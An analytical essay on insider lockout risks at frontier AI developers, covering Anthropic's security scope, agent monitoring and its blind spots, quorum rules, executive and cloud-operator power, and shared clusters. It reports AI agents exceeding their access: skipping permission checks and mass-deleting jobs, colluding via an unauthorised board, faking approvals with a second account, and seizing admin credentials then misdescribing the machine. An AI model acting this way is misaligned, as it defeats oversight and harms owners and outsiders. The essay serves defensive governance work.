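Anthropic designed its ASL-3 protections to stop criminals, hacktivists, corporate spies and unsophisticated insiders, but not sophisticated insiders. It defines sophisticated insiders as people who have permanent access to systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access, regardless of their skill or motive. Most administrators of a training cluster would meet this definition, because the servers and storage they run handle the weights.

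Until May 2025, Anthropic's policy excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning people working for a government or under its pressure. Version 2.2 widened the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Anthropic called the change minor, but it was large for lockouts, because neither Terry Childs nor Daniel Rhyne was working for a foreign state. Critics also dispute whether a cloud provider's staff belong in the excluded group.

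Anthropic may still have controls that restrain these people, but the exclusion means it does not claim those controls would stop them. It acknowledges that stopping them would take more investment in security than it has yet made. This is difficult because the people who repair a cluster need rights that would also let them damage it. Still, a board that hears its company meets ASL-3 learns almost nothing about whether one administrator could lock out the rest.

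### The August report

The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) was published on 14 August and covers the period to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's account of the document, lists the same ten controls as the February edition. Sophisticated insiders and the most capable state attackers remain out of scope. Anthropic adds that no frontier developer can currently defend against such attackers.

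Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten controls without saying which six. The February list had a redaction on only one. The company may have found more weaknesses or become more open about the ones it knew of.

Anthropic's monitoring of AI agents changed more. In February, one Claude model checked at least 10 per cent of the code edits and commands that its coding agent produced for over 90 per cent of employees. By the summer there were two monitors. One checked all output that came from the most common agent programs and involved long reasoning by the model. The other checked 25 per cent of potentially harmful actions by common coding agents and 0.2 per cent of other internal traffic that showed signs of tool use. Researchers read about 50 cases a week themselves, up from about 20.

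Random sampling has the same weakness here as in audits of approvals. The second monitor would miss a single harmful action by a coding agent three times out of four. At a sampling rate of 0.2 per cent, it would have only an 18 per cent chance of sampling any of 100 harmful actions.

A filter then screens the alarms before anyone reads them. *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi's commentary on the August edition, reports that the filter reduced false alarms by a factor of about 185 but removed most of the true ones in two tests. The monitors also work after the event, so they could shorten a lockout by alerting the owners but could not prevent one.

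### The roadmap to 2027

Anthropic updated its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety goals with target dates, on 19 October 2026. By January 2027 it wants to keep central records of all its critical AI development work. AI systems would search the records for security threats and worrying behaviour by insiders, "both human and AI". This could reveal a lockout sooner, provided the administrators under review cannot alter the records and the alerts reach someone who can act on them. The administrator of such a system would know a great deal about everyone else's work and would need supervision from outside the team.

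The company's other main security goal is to complete, by July 2027, a strong majority of a list of improvements that would protect its weights and training from attack. In October it added physical security for data centres and security for its computing platform, because it is building more data centres and running more of its software directly on physical machines. The shift to physical machines affects recovery as well as theft, because a developer that runs its own machines cannot ask a cloud provider to restore its access.

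Anthropic's early ideas for ambitious security research included a trial of continuous vetting for staff in high-risk roles, according to Anthropic's *Previous goals*, an archive of earlier roadmap entries. The company chose two other projects:

- The first was a prototype of a working environment with isolated networks. Isolation could keep out a dismissed administrator who still had a working password, but it could also keep out colleagues trying to repair the cluster from home. Anthropic tested how much the arrangement would slow its work and left most of the physical security for later.
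- The second checks that a model's output comes from a particular set of weights. After a lockout, this could help the owners confirm that the insider had not replaced the model.

*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by thezvi, describes the roadmap's contents as public goals rather than commitments. Anthropic has already moved the dates of some of these goals. In May 2026 it postponed the first stage of the isolation project from 15 May to 30 September so that staff could work on the broader list of improvements.

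### How much outsiders have checked

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, has reviewed some of Anthropic's safety reports. In February it reviewed the unredacted version of a report on possible sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's most capable model (METR, 2026). Anthropic answered more than two dozen of METR's questions, and METR also assessed the redactions.

The review of the August report drew on less information. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the section on misalignment, in which an AI system acts in ways its developer did not intend. They relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions.

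Reviewers can find a weak argument by reading a document, but someone has to submit a request with only one signature to learn whether an approval program refuses it. The nearest example in Anthropic's disclosures is a test of its agent monitoring. A METR employee spent three weeks in February and March looking for weaknesses and found several new ones, some of which Anthropic has fixed. thezvi notes that none was as severe as those the company already knew about, which is only partly reassuring.

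A similar exercise for administrators could take a day. An outside tester would ask one administrator to attempt a harmless version of each action that could remove the other administrators, and record which attempts the system blocked.

Such tests matter because a safeguard can stop working without anyone noticing. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on the traffic of contractors who rate its models' answers. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what they would have flagged. About 133 million exchanges went unfiltered before the company corrected the setting. A later review of stored transcripts found no evidence of worrying misuse. An approval rule could fail in the same way if one setting controlled both the rule and its log.

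Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with the power to oversee the company, has been able to request outside reviews of risk reports and approve the reviewers. According to thezvi, it did not request one for August. Anthropic has since promised to give independent evaluators deeper access, and Jurkovic and colleagues expect different terms for future reviews.

### OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

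In a June 2024 post about its research infrastructure, OpenAI described AccessManager, an internal program that sends access requests to approvers and can make the access they grant expire. OpenAI required more than one party to approve access to storage containing sensitive research model weights. As with Anthropic's rule, the main uncertainty about lockouts is who can change the program's policies and who can restore it if it fails.

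Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommends stronger security as models become more capable. Its 2025 versions took their security levels from RAND's study of weight theft and recommended up to the fourth of five levels for models that could automate AI research. Google's account of its production systems gives more detail about administrator access, describing safe proxies, expiring rights and emergency logins. But it covers the machines that run Google's services and does not establish that every research cluster follows the same rules.

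In February 2025 Meta published a framework that would restrict its most dangerous models to a small number of experts and protect those models against hacking and theft. The framework does not specify how Meta would regain control if an administrator misused their position.

xAI's framework of August 2025 claimed that its security was good enough to stop a motivated non-state actor from stealing critical information about its models. This describes a result without explaining how xAI achieves it. An overseer would still need to know who administers the company's clusters and who can overrule them.

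All four documents are older than Anthropic's risk reports, and the companies may have changed their controls since. A company can also have good safeguards and say little about them, so the documents cannot show whose clusters are most secure.

### RAND's levels and the SL5 draft

RAND's 2024 study grades a developer's security by the strongest attacker it could probably stop from stealing the weights:

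| Level | Attackers |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Leading state agencies carrying out routine operations |
| SL5 | The most capable states carrying out their top-priority operations |

The study includes insiders at SL3, but only as potential thieves, because it leaves out attacks on availability. A developer could in principle reach SL5 and still have one root administrator whom nobody could overrule.

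The SL5 draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues comes closer to addressing this. Version 0.1, from March 2026, would apply NIST's dual authorization control to operations on the models it covers and on their keys. It would also require at least one custodian to come from the highest vetting tier and two people to be present in protected areas.

The rule on keys would stop a single administrator from destroying the only key to a company's checkpoints. The draft may do less to prevent other forms of lockout, such as removing a colleague from the identity provider. That may not count as an operation on a model or a key, even though it may affect who can approve such operations. A developer adopting the standard could close this gap by applying dual authorization to every account that can approve an operation or appoint an approver.

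Vetting makes a dishonest custodian less likely, but it can leave too few people able to act, so a developer would need at least two people in the highest tier.

The two-person rule for protected areas would prevent someone from working alone on a server's hardware controller. It would also require calling in two people when a machine fails at night. The NSA's experience suggests that a developer would need regular inspections to make sure staff follow the rule. The standard is still a draft, and no developer has to adopt it.

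### Legal duties in Europe and California

The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter must specify which attackers they intend to withstand, and these must include insiders. The code also calls for background checks on staff and contractors who could reach unreleased weights or "systems that manage the access" to them. Those who could reach such systems would include many identity administrators.

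The code also counts AI models among insider threats, because a model might copy its own weights or sabotage its developer's work. Its security aims are to prevent unauthorised release, unauthorised access and theft. A background check may keep out someone likely to cause a lockout, but the code sets no time limit for recovering from one. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the whole code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta declined to sign.

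California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework that describes how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer "by internal or external parties". The law therefore covers insiders but leaves the choice of controls to the developer. Anthropic addresses the law's specific thresholds in separate compliance documents.

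SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state. Unauthorised access to model weights counts as such an incident when it causes death or injury. A company that lost control of its cluster for a week, with no injuries and no harm to the weights, would probably not have to report the loss on that ground, so lockouts at AI developers could remain as hard to count as those at other companies.

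### Theft controls in a lockout

Anthropic's controls, its 2024 plans, the SL5 draft and the EU code are a fair sample of what developers do or might have to do about insiders. Few of these measures would do much to constrain an administrator who already had the right to remove colleagues.

| Measure | Could it prevent a lockout? | Could it shorten one? |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on outgoing data | No | No |
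| Second approval for access to weights | Only if it also covers administrators' accounts, keys and recovery routes | No, and a missing approver could delay repairs |
| Hardware sign-in keys and approved devices | Only if the attacker is using someone else's password | No |
| Hourly re-authentication | No | Yes, if the owners control the identity provider |
| Privileged work only from approved networks | Sometimes, if the insider has already left | No, and it could block staff working from elsewhere |
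| Central monitoring | No | Yes, if alerts reach someone the insider cannot shut out |
| Reviewed configuration files | Sometimes, if every change must pass review | Yes |
| Dual authorization for model keys | Yes, for the destruction of a key by one person | No |
| Background checks | They make one less likely | No |

Hourly re-authentication helps whoever controls the identity provider. When the owners disable a hostile administrator's account, that person's cloud sessions end within the hour. But if the hostile administrator controls the identity provider, the colleagues they lock out lose their sessions just as quickly. In the earlier recovery example, two officers signed in as the cloud root user two hours after the lockout. By then hourly re-authentication would have ended everyone else's cloud sessions, so the officers' separate root login would have been the only way left to get in.

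Some defences against theft can obstruct recovery unless the company plans for both. Anthropic prevents anyone from writing model weights to storage outside its security perimeter, so a checkpoint copy under a separate administrator must be in a location the company approved beforehand. Network and device rules must also allow the recovery staff's computers. Whoever maintains the lists of approved locations and devices may be able to shut others out by changing them, so changes to these lists also need a second person's approval.

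None of Anthropic's ten controls provides a way for a system's owners to regain access after they have lost control of it. The company writes that its security program includes measures to contain and repair incidents, but its list does not describe emergency accounts, quorums or recovery drills. A developer could safely publish some of this information. For example, it could state that no single person can revoke every other administrator's access, and give the date and duration of its last recovery drill, without naming a system or a credential holder. An outside tester could confirm each statement.

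### The rights an AI agent inherits

An AI agent often works through the account or session of the employee who started it, so it has that employee's permissions. An engineer who can delete anyone's jobs may give the same power to an agent whose task is to delete a few old ones, and that agent can cause damage even if it isn't hostile.

Anthropic disclosed a case of this kind in August 2026. An employee had given an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The company was neither logging nor automatically monitoring this employee's use of AI. Old instructions caused the agent to start other agents that skipped the usual permission checks. One of them deleted a large number of jobs, which is how staff found out what was happening.

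Anthropic thinks the agent meant to delete only its own jobs and made a mistake, but it has no monitoring record that could confirm this. The company kept control of the cluster, but a similar mistake by an agent with permission to remove accounts could have locked administrators out. Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping the checks. Its monitoring still does not cover every employee or all use of sensitive clusters.

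Asking the user to approve each command has had limited success. Anthropic reported in February that its coding agent usually asks users to approve any command they have not already allowed. Because nearly all of these commands are harmless, users have become less careful. Most let the agent make code changes and run simple commands without asking. The company also found that Claude Opus 4.6 very rarely used credentials in ways the user had not intended.

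It is safer to give each agent its own account, with an expiry time and only the rights its task requires. Any agents it starts should receive the same rights or fewer. Ordinary training work does not require an agent to change administrators' accounts, encryption keys or its own monitoring. This arrangement creates more accounts to manage and more interruptions when a task needs extra rights, so engineers will be tempted to lend an agent their own session again.

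### Copies of one model as approvers

A company could use a second AI agent to approve the first one's requests. This is fast, and the approver never gets tired. But if both agents run on the same model, they are likely to overlook the same things.

Suppose each of two approvers misses a share p of harmful requests, and let r be the correlation between their mistakes. The chance that both miss the same request is

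p² + r × p × (1 − p)

If two copies of an agent act as approvers, each misses 10 per cent of bad changes, and their mistakes are unrelated, the correlation r is 0 and only 1 per cent of bad changes get past both. If r is 0.8, 8.2 per cent get past both, so the second approver adds very little. If the copies always make the same mistakes, r is 1 and 10 per cent get past both. These values are illustrative, since nobody has published a correlation for agents approving changes to administrators' access.

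Anthropic has published early test results for a model that reviews the work of agents. The reviewer caught 91 per cent of 187 artificial cases of subtle attacks and missed about 17. A second copy that read the same records would probably miss many of those 17 too. The reviewer also caught all five cases that researchers had made by altering real records, but five are too few to show much.

Anthropic also uses a Claude model to review code changes, and thezvi infers that people no longer do most of these reviews. If Claude also wrote the change, the reviewer may miss the same errors as the author, including errors in configuration files that set who can administer a cluster. At least for these files, a person with different information should make the final decision on changes.

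Copies of a model can also act together. In July 2026, during a security evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. The agents were supposed to be isolated from each other but had exchanged messages on an unauthorised board. A rule requiring three approvals would offer little protection if all three approvers came from a group like this.

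One agent may control both sides of an approval. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute ran a security exercise 122 times with several models, giving them internet access and removing their usual safeguards. Ten runs led to unauthorised actions against real targets. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the most serious was an attempt to insert harmful code into a public software project. The agent proposed the change from one account and used a second account it controlled to make it look as though someone had approved it. An approval program that counted accounts rather than the people behind them could have accepted the change.

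### Credentials that agents find

An agent may also use credentials that nobody assigned to it. In a January 2026 security exercise, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had to break into a test system. It accidentally made the target unreachable and tried eight times to abandon the task, but the test software gave it no way to stop. Because of a configuration error, it also had internet access, although its instructions stated otherwise.

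SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* reports that a Claude agent found a machine belonging to an unrelated organisation. The agent discovered a password in a file, used it to gain administrator access, collected more credentials and changed settings to make access easier. It considered that the machine might belong to an outsider in only 1 per cent of its reasoning blocks. When questioned later, it described the machine as part of the exercise every time.

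Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions three other incidents, disclosed by the company in July, in which its models gained unauthorised access during evaluations. Anthropic has since strengthened its test environments and monitoring, and now sets requirements for outside partners that run unreleased models without cyber safeguards. According to SC Media, METR will investigate all four incidents independently.

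People have also directed agents to collect credentials. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used the company's coding agent against about 30 organisations. The agent gathered passwords and tested which systems they opened, although it sometimes wrongly reported that it had working credentials.

These cases are weak evidence of how often agents misuse credentials in ordinary work, because the models in the evaluations were told to attack something and ran without their usual safeguards, and people chose the targets in the espionage case. None of the agents is known to have locked an owner out. The cases do show that an agent can find a password, recognise what it opens and use it to gain administrative rights.

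People who hold credentials for AI models can misuse them without help from an agent. In April 2026, contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to get a key to several Anthropic models, including one that was not generally available, which they could reach for about two weeks. Anthropic cut them off within 90 minutes of finding out, so nearly all the delay was in detecting the access, as it was at Ruby Central.

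An organisation that diagrams its credentials should include its agents. The diagram should have an arrow from each agent to every credential it can read, including passwords in old files and scripts, even if its task doesn't require them. If someone could use one of those credentials to remove all the administrators, the organisation should move it out of the agent's reach and replace it, because the agent or its user may already have a copy.

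## Executives, infrastructure owners and joint projects

A quorum can stop any one administrator from taking over a cluster, but it gives much less protection against the chief executive who can dismiss the administrators, the cloud company that owns the machines, or the partner whose building houses a joint project. These parties may not need an administrative credential, because they control the people who hold one, or the hardware and its power supply.

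### Orders, dismissals and replacements

An executive can order the members of a quorum to approve a request, dismiss those who refuse, or appoint replacements who will agree. Suppose five employees each have an 80 per cent chance of obeying an improper order, and decide independently. A 3-of-5 quorum would then approve the request 94 per cent of the time. If the rule also required approval from an outsider with a 10 per cent chance of agreeing, the figure would fall to about 9 per cent.

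Employees who hold administrative credentials often have good reason to obey executives. Executives are normally entitled to decide who administers the company's systems, and an employee may not know whether an order to remove a colleague is part of a reorganisation or an attempt to take control.

A company can let executives dismiss staff freely but limit how fast the quorum's members change. It could, for example, allow one new holder every 30 days and have the system notify the board each time. An executive with no allies among the five holders would then need at least 60 days to install three. Dismissing three holders at once would leave too few for a quorum, so the board should approve deputies in advance.

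The rules also have to work when the board dismisses the chief executive. Credential holders need to know whose instructions to follow from that moment, and someone such as the company secretary must be able to have the executive's access withdrawn. When police detained Multichain's chief executive, his team had no way to withdraw his access because the servers ran under his personal account.

### Anthropic's recommendation on chief executives

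The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 24 February recommends that developers of very capable AI restrict the ability of staff, "up to and including the company's CEO", to bypass internal rules on using the company's models. The restrictions would also cover the most privileged technical employees. The aim is to prevent even malicious insiders with the greatest possible access from getting significant help from the AI in causing a catastrophe.

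This is a recommendation for the whole industry. Anthropic lists its own plans separately and says it cannot commit to the industry-wide measures unilaterally. Its plans for the same stage include searching central records for worrying behaviour by insiders, but they do not include a specific limit on the chief executive.

Anthropic promises to require a strong safety argument, along the lines of its recommendations, if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It promises to delay development as needed to make that argument, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead. If all its competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments, it promises to match them.

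The recommendation applies only once AI can automate or dramatically speed up the work of large research teams. In February, Anthropic's working test was whether a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective from 8 July, keeps the clause on chief executives but changes the test. A developer now reaches the threshold in either of two ways:

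- Its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic defines as within a factor of five.
- AI progress doubles in speed, and automated research is plausibly a substantial cause.

The clause covers misuse of models, so a chief executive who complied with it could still order administrators to lock a research team out of the cluster. Restrictions on using a model depend on whoever administers the machines it runs on, so a company that wanted to bind its chief executive would also have to limit the executive's power over those administrators.

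### Control of advanced AI by a few people

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue for such limits in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They consider AI systems that surpass the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber attack. Anyone who tries to seize power today needs soldiers, officials and workers to cooperate, and the attempt can fail if enough of them refuse. If AI systems that obeyed one leader could do these people's work, the leader would no longer need their cooperation.

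The leader of an AI company could also train models with a hidden loyalty. Those models might help build the next generation and pass the loyalty on, until it reached systems that an army or government used. Alternatively, an executive or official could demand sole access to the most capable models on grounds of security or productivity.

An executive who controlled the training cluster could exclude safety researchers and auditors from it, which would make it easier to hide a model's loyalty to the executive or keep a model for private use. If AI agents had replaced the administrators, the executive might not have to persuade any human to reach a quorum.

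In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expect developers to use their most advanced systems internally first, and perhaps never to release some of them. A company that used such a system to speed up its own research could then accumulate economic and political power without the public knowing, which is another reason outsiders might notice too late.

Forethought recommends security that works even against senior executives, and sharing powerful capabilities with several independent parties. It also wants developers to disclose how they use their computing power. It concedes that a determined leader could remove many of these safeguards, but expects government oversight and technically enforced terms of service to be more durable because no leader can remove them alone.

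The argument is about a possible future, and no recorded case supports it. It depends on AI far more capable than the systems of April 2025, when Forethought published it. Two of the three dangers also require governments or armies to adopt such systems. But a company would probably find it easier to limit its chief executive before the position carried that much power.

### Speed, authority and the risk of a staff veto

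Executives sometimes have to act quickly. If an intruder is copying model weights at night, a chief executive who must first find an outside key holder may act too late. This is a good reason to let executives order a pause on their own authority, but a weaker one to let them permanently remove administrators, change the quorum's membership or switch off the logs, since these steps can usually wait a day.

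Another objection is that executives have legitimate authority. The owners and the law hold them responsible for the company, and executives cannot fulfil that responsibility if engineers can overrule them. The objection is persuasive for ordinary decisions, such as which project gets more accelerators. It is weaker against a limit the board has adopted, because the chief executive answers to the board. Many companies already require a second signature on large payments for similar reasons. However, a founder with enough votes to replace the directors can also remove the limit.

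The most serious danger is that unaccountable staff could veto management's decisions. Terry Childs kept his managers out of San Francisco's network because he believed they were unfit to hold its passwords. A quorum of five engineers could do the same to a lawful management, perhaps with equal confidence in their judgment.

A company can reduce this danger by making refusals temporary. The credential holders would check that a request is genuine and follows the agreed procedure, without judging whether it is wise. If they refused, the request would go to the full board, which would have two days to decide. An executive acting improperly would have to explain the request to the directors, and stubborn engineers could cause only a short delay.

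Credential holders need a safe way to report improper pressure. Under Anthropic's policy, staff can report suspected violations anonymously and choose among several recipients. When a report concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive who implements the policy, at least one recipient must be a board member. The policy does not explicitly require this for reports about the chief executive.

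### Holders outside the chain of command

A board member is the most obvious outside holder, because the board can dismiss the chief executive. A director who holds a necessary share can block a request by withholding that share. Verifying the request is harder, since many directors work part-time and get most of their information from the executives they supervise. Directors therefore need access to an engineer who does not report to management.

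Anthropic's policy gives its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust a role mainly in the company's risk reports. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve each report and make the final decision about deployment, then inform the board and the trust. The board and the trust must also approve the report if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other developers already impose. The trust can also request an outside review.

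The policy gives neither body credentials or a say in who administers the cluster. If the trust discovered that one person could lock out everyone else, nothing in the policy would let it order a fix. The trust also depends on what the company tells it. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from an AI governance research centre, welcomes the extra transparency but finds that the risk reports and safety roadmap still largely rely on self-reporting.

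Employees can provide a further check. In February, Anthropic promised to share its unredacted reports with all staff who have regular clearance. Under the July version, at least 200 employees receive the unredacted report, and the other cleared staff receive a minimally redacted one. An employee who knows the cluster might spot a false description of its access controls, but would not gain the power to block anything by reading the report.

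An auditor can verify more than a trustee who only reads reports. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose giving auditors secure access to internal systems, governance records, staff and data on how a company allocates its computing power. They define four levels of assurance:

- The first level represents the best of current practice and still relies heavily on information from the company.
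- The second, their near-term goal for the leading developers, involves more internal access and less reliance on the company's statements.
- The third and fourth are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. Only at the fourth could an auditor rule out significant deception by the company.

An auditor today could not rule out that an executive had hidden a spare root credential. The auditor could still watch the chief executive submit a harmless request with too few approvals and see whether the system refuses it. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to expire when their assumptions no longer hold. For a quorum requirement, the auditor would have to repeat the test whenever a holder, an approval rule or the administrator of the approval program changed.

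Auditors normally can't block an action. The company could give its audit firm a share of the key, but the firm would then be auditing its own decisions, so a different firm should check the quorum. A firm that depends on the company's fees may also hesitate to refuse the company's chief executive. Brundage and colleagues recommend disclosing financial ties and requiring a waiting period before people move between auditors and AI companies. Both rules would also suit outside key holders.

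Another possible holder of a share is the dedicated board that Stix and colleagues propose to supervise how a company uses its most advanced AI internally. A technical team would monitor the systems for the board. The board would be a useful check on the chief executive only if the executive could not appoint and dismiss its members.

Outside holders of a key share can block only actions that require that share. A chief executive might get around them by ordering staff to rebuild a cluster from backups under new accounts, much as the operator of the DNS root key may drill open its outside officers' deposit boxes in an emergency. To prevent this, the company would have to require the outsider's share for the backup key too, which would slow recovery from a real disaster.

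### What a cloud operator can suspend, read or delete

A cloud operator runs the system that authenticates the customer's root user, and can suspend the whole account without knowing the root password. A company that keeps its own servers in a rented building faces less risk from its landlord, who controls physical access and electricity but not the accounts.

| Operator's power | What can limit it | What the operator can still do |
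|---|---|---|
| Suspend the account or turn off the machines | A notice period and narrow grounds for suspension | Stop the training job and argue about the contract afterwards |
| Read stored checkpoints | Encryption with a key the operator does not hold | Copy the encrypted files and see their size and timing |
| Read the weights during training | Hardware that encrypts memory and reports what software is running | Exploit a flaw in the hardware |
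| Delete checkpoints | Retention rules and copies held elsewhere | Destroy every copy on its own machines |

Encrypting the storage does not protect a model while it trains, because the accelerators have to compute with the unencrypted weights. Some processors can keep data encrypted in memory and decrypt it only inside the chip. They also produce a signed report of the software they are running, and the customer's key service can release the decryption key only if the report matches what the customer expects. The customer must still trust the chip's manufacturer, and the chip has to resist tampering by people who can open the server.

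AWS says its Nitro servers give none of its staff, however senior, a way to reach customers' data, and a security firm that reviewed the design found no gaps in it. Critics reply that attackers with unlimited physical access have often defeated secure hardware. Even if AWS is right, the design protects only the secrecy of data, and an operator can still turn off a server or delete an encrypted checkpoint.

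A customer that keeps its encryption key outside the cloud can withdraw it, making the operator's stored copies of the weights unreadable. This does not affect weights already in a running machine's memory, but the job will eventually fail without the key. The operator can cause the same failure by cutting the connection to the customer's key service.

### Contract terms

A contract cannot physically stop an operator from suspending an account, but it can make a suspension less likely and give the customer time to prepare. The customer should look for four things:

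- **Suspension:** the permitted reasons, such as unpaid bills or a security threat, and how much notice the operator must give
- **Retention:** how long the operator must keep the data after a suspension, and whether the customer can retrieve it during a dispute
- **Instructions:** which officers must jointly approve a change of account ownership or a reset of the root credential
- **Government orders:** whether the operator must tell the customer about an order to hand over data or stop the machines, where the law allows it

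The rule on instructions also protects against the customer's own executives. Without it, a provider might accept the chief executive as the company's representative and reset the root credential on request, bypassing the quorum. But if both named officers have left or are unavailable, the company may have trouble proving its ownership.

The value of a notice period depends on how much data the company has to move. Over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection, a 1.3-terabyte checkpoint like those of the Solar Open run would take about 17 minutes to copy, and the cluster's full storage of 2,250 terabytes would take about 21 days. A week's notice would therefore be enough to copy the model but perhaps not all the training data, and the company would still have to find other machines.

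### Whether cloud staff are insiders

Anthropic runs its models in data centres owned by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, all of which also develop AI. Its ASL-3 security standard covers theft by corporate espionage teams but has excluded sophisticated insiders since May 2025. A public dispute arose over whether the exclusion extends to people at the cloud companies.

In *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (2025), Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued that Anthropic was probably violating its Responsible Scaling Policy. He argued that "insiders" meant people who work for Anthropic, so the policy's security standard had to cover espionage by the cloud companies. He wrote that if a senior executive at a cloud company approved a theft, the company's team would have virtually unlimited physical access to the machines holding the model weights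 and could probably extract the weights.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy head of information security, replied that the company applied its ASL-3 protections to every cloud environment and had made no exceptions. He could not discuss specific partnerships. According to Habryka, Clinton later added that the May 2025 exclusion of sophisticated insiders dealt with the concern.

Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic, agreed that the scenario was outside the policy's scope. He cited CISA's definition of an insider, which includes vendors. He also doubted that the cloud companies had teams for stealing from their partners or that their executives would approve such a theft. Habryka estimated about a 6 per cent chance that any of the three would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year.

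The policy defined a sophisticated insider as someone with access to systems that process model weights, which Habryka estimated could describe 2,000 to 3,000 people. Karnofsky said he had been thinking only of people with authorised access to the weights themselves, and did not know why the policy used the broader phrase. His reading excludes far fewer people from the standard, which would then have to cover a data-centre technician who can reach a server but has no permission to see the weights. Karnofsky had the impression that Anthropic was well protected against such people. Habryka doubted it, and neither published evidence that could settle the question.

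Karnofsky has the better case on what "insider" generally means, since an operator's staff have authorised access to the machines. But the policy was also a public promise, and Habryka is more persuasive on that point because readers could not tell from it which people Anthropic had excluded. Karnofsky said he would push for clearer wording. The 2026 versions mention "employees and other insiders", which suggests the broader meaning, but their recommendations do not define the term.

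The dispute was about theft. The classification matters less for a lockout, because a cloud company can suspend a customer's account whether or not the customer counts the cloud company's staff as insiders.

### Projects with several owners

Rising costs may push companies and governments to share clusters. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) estimates that the largest training run possible by 2030 could need five gigawatts of power and cumulative investment of hundreds of billions of dollars. Belfield proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies to train the most advanced models at a few heavily guarded sites. The partnership would begin with a pilot project and gradually absorb others.

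Belfield argues that a joint project could be more legitimate, more secure and less open to misuse than one run by a single company or state. Forethought advises governments to avoid a single central project unless they need one to reduce other risks, because it worries that a few people would control the project. A joint project would reduce that risk if several partners had real power over it. But a vote in a joint committee gives a partner little power if another partner can keep everyone else out of the data center.

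### Three partners and one host

Suppose partners A, B and C pay equal shares of a 90-day training run on 15,000 accelerators at A's data centre. At $3 per accelerator-hour, the run costs $1.08 million a day, or about $97 million in total. The partners encrypt every checkpoint with a key that any two of them can use together. Their contract forbids any partner from using the weights without another's consent.

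On day 60, the partners quarrel about who may use the finished model. Decrypting a stored checkpoint requires shares from two partners. A cannot decrypt one alone or lawfully use the weights, but it can stop the model from being used by turning off the power. B and C together have enough shares to decrypt a checkpoint, but the checkpoints are in A's building.

A can also destroy the checkpoints, and repeating the first 60 days would then cost about $65 million. It may be able to copy the weights from the running accelerators, as a cloud operator might. The 2-of-3 rule does not prevent this copying, because the running job has already decrypted the weights it needs.

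A is also at risk. If B and C had a checkpoint and another cluster, they could finish the model without A, even though A had paid for a third of it. A's control of the power supply discourages them from trying. An agreement that took away all of A's leverage might leave the project without a host.

### A second site, escrowed copies and arbitration

The partners could reduce A's power by preparing a second site, placing copies of the checkpoints with a neutral agent, or agreeing in advance who will settle disputes.

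| Safeguard | If the host turns off the power | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Second site | Training can continue elsewhere | It costs a lot and is useless without a recent checkpoint |
| Escrowed copies | The other partners keep the work already done | The copies do not provide machines to run them on |
| Arbitration | Someone can order the host to restore power or pay damages | The host may ignore the order |

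Escrowed copies are the cheapest protection. If the project sent a checkpoint to the escrow agent every day, a shutdown on day 60 would destroy at most about $1.1 million of work. If there were a 5 per cent chance of both such a shutdown and the loss of A's copies, the arrangement would be worth up to about $3.2 million, far more than the cost of storing daily checkpoints for three months. The agent also needs the training code, the configuration and any data the partners could not get again.

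The agent should hold encrypted copies and no shares of the key, so that it cannot use the model. But then it also cannot tell a genuine checkpoint from a file of random numbers, so B and C should decrypt a copy every week or so, load it on separate machines and compare its test results with those of the live run. The test briefly gives B and C a readable model, so A will want a witness present.

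A will also want limits on when the agent can release a copy. The contract could allow a release after a seven-day stoppage, but A might then prevent the release by restarting the machines for an hour every six days. Counting the total hours of stoppage in a month would prevent this. The agent needs its own evidence of whether the machines are running, and B and C have to trust that it will not side with A.

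A second site with 3,000 accelerators would take 150 days to complete the last 30 days of the run, assuming that speed falls in proportion to the number of machines. Keeping it idle for the whole 90 days would cost about $19 million. If the chance of a shutdown were 5 per cent, that expense would be justified only if the site would avoid a loss of more than about $390 million. Using the machines for other research in the meantime would make the site much cheaper. It should be in a building that A does not control, and B and C would need to agree on who runs it, or they will have the same problem with a new host.

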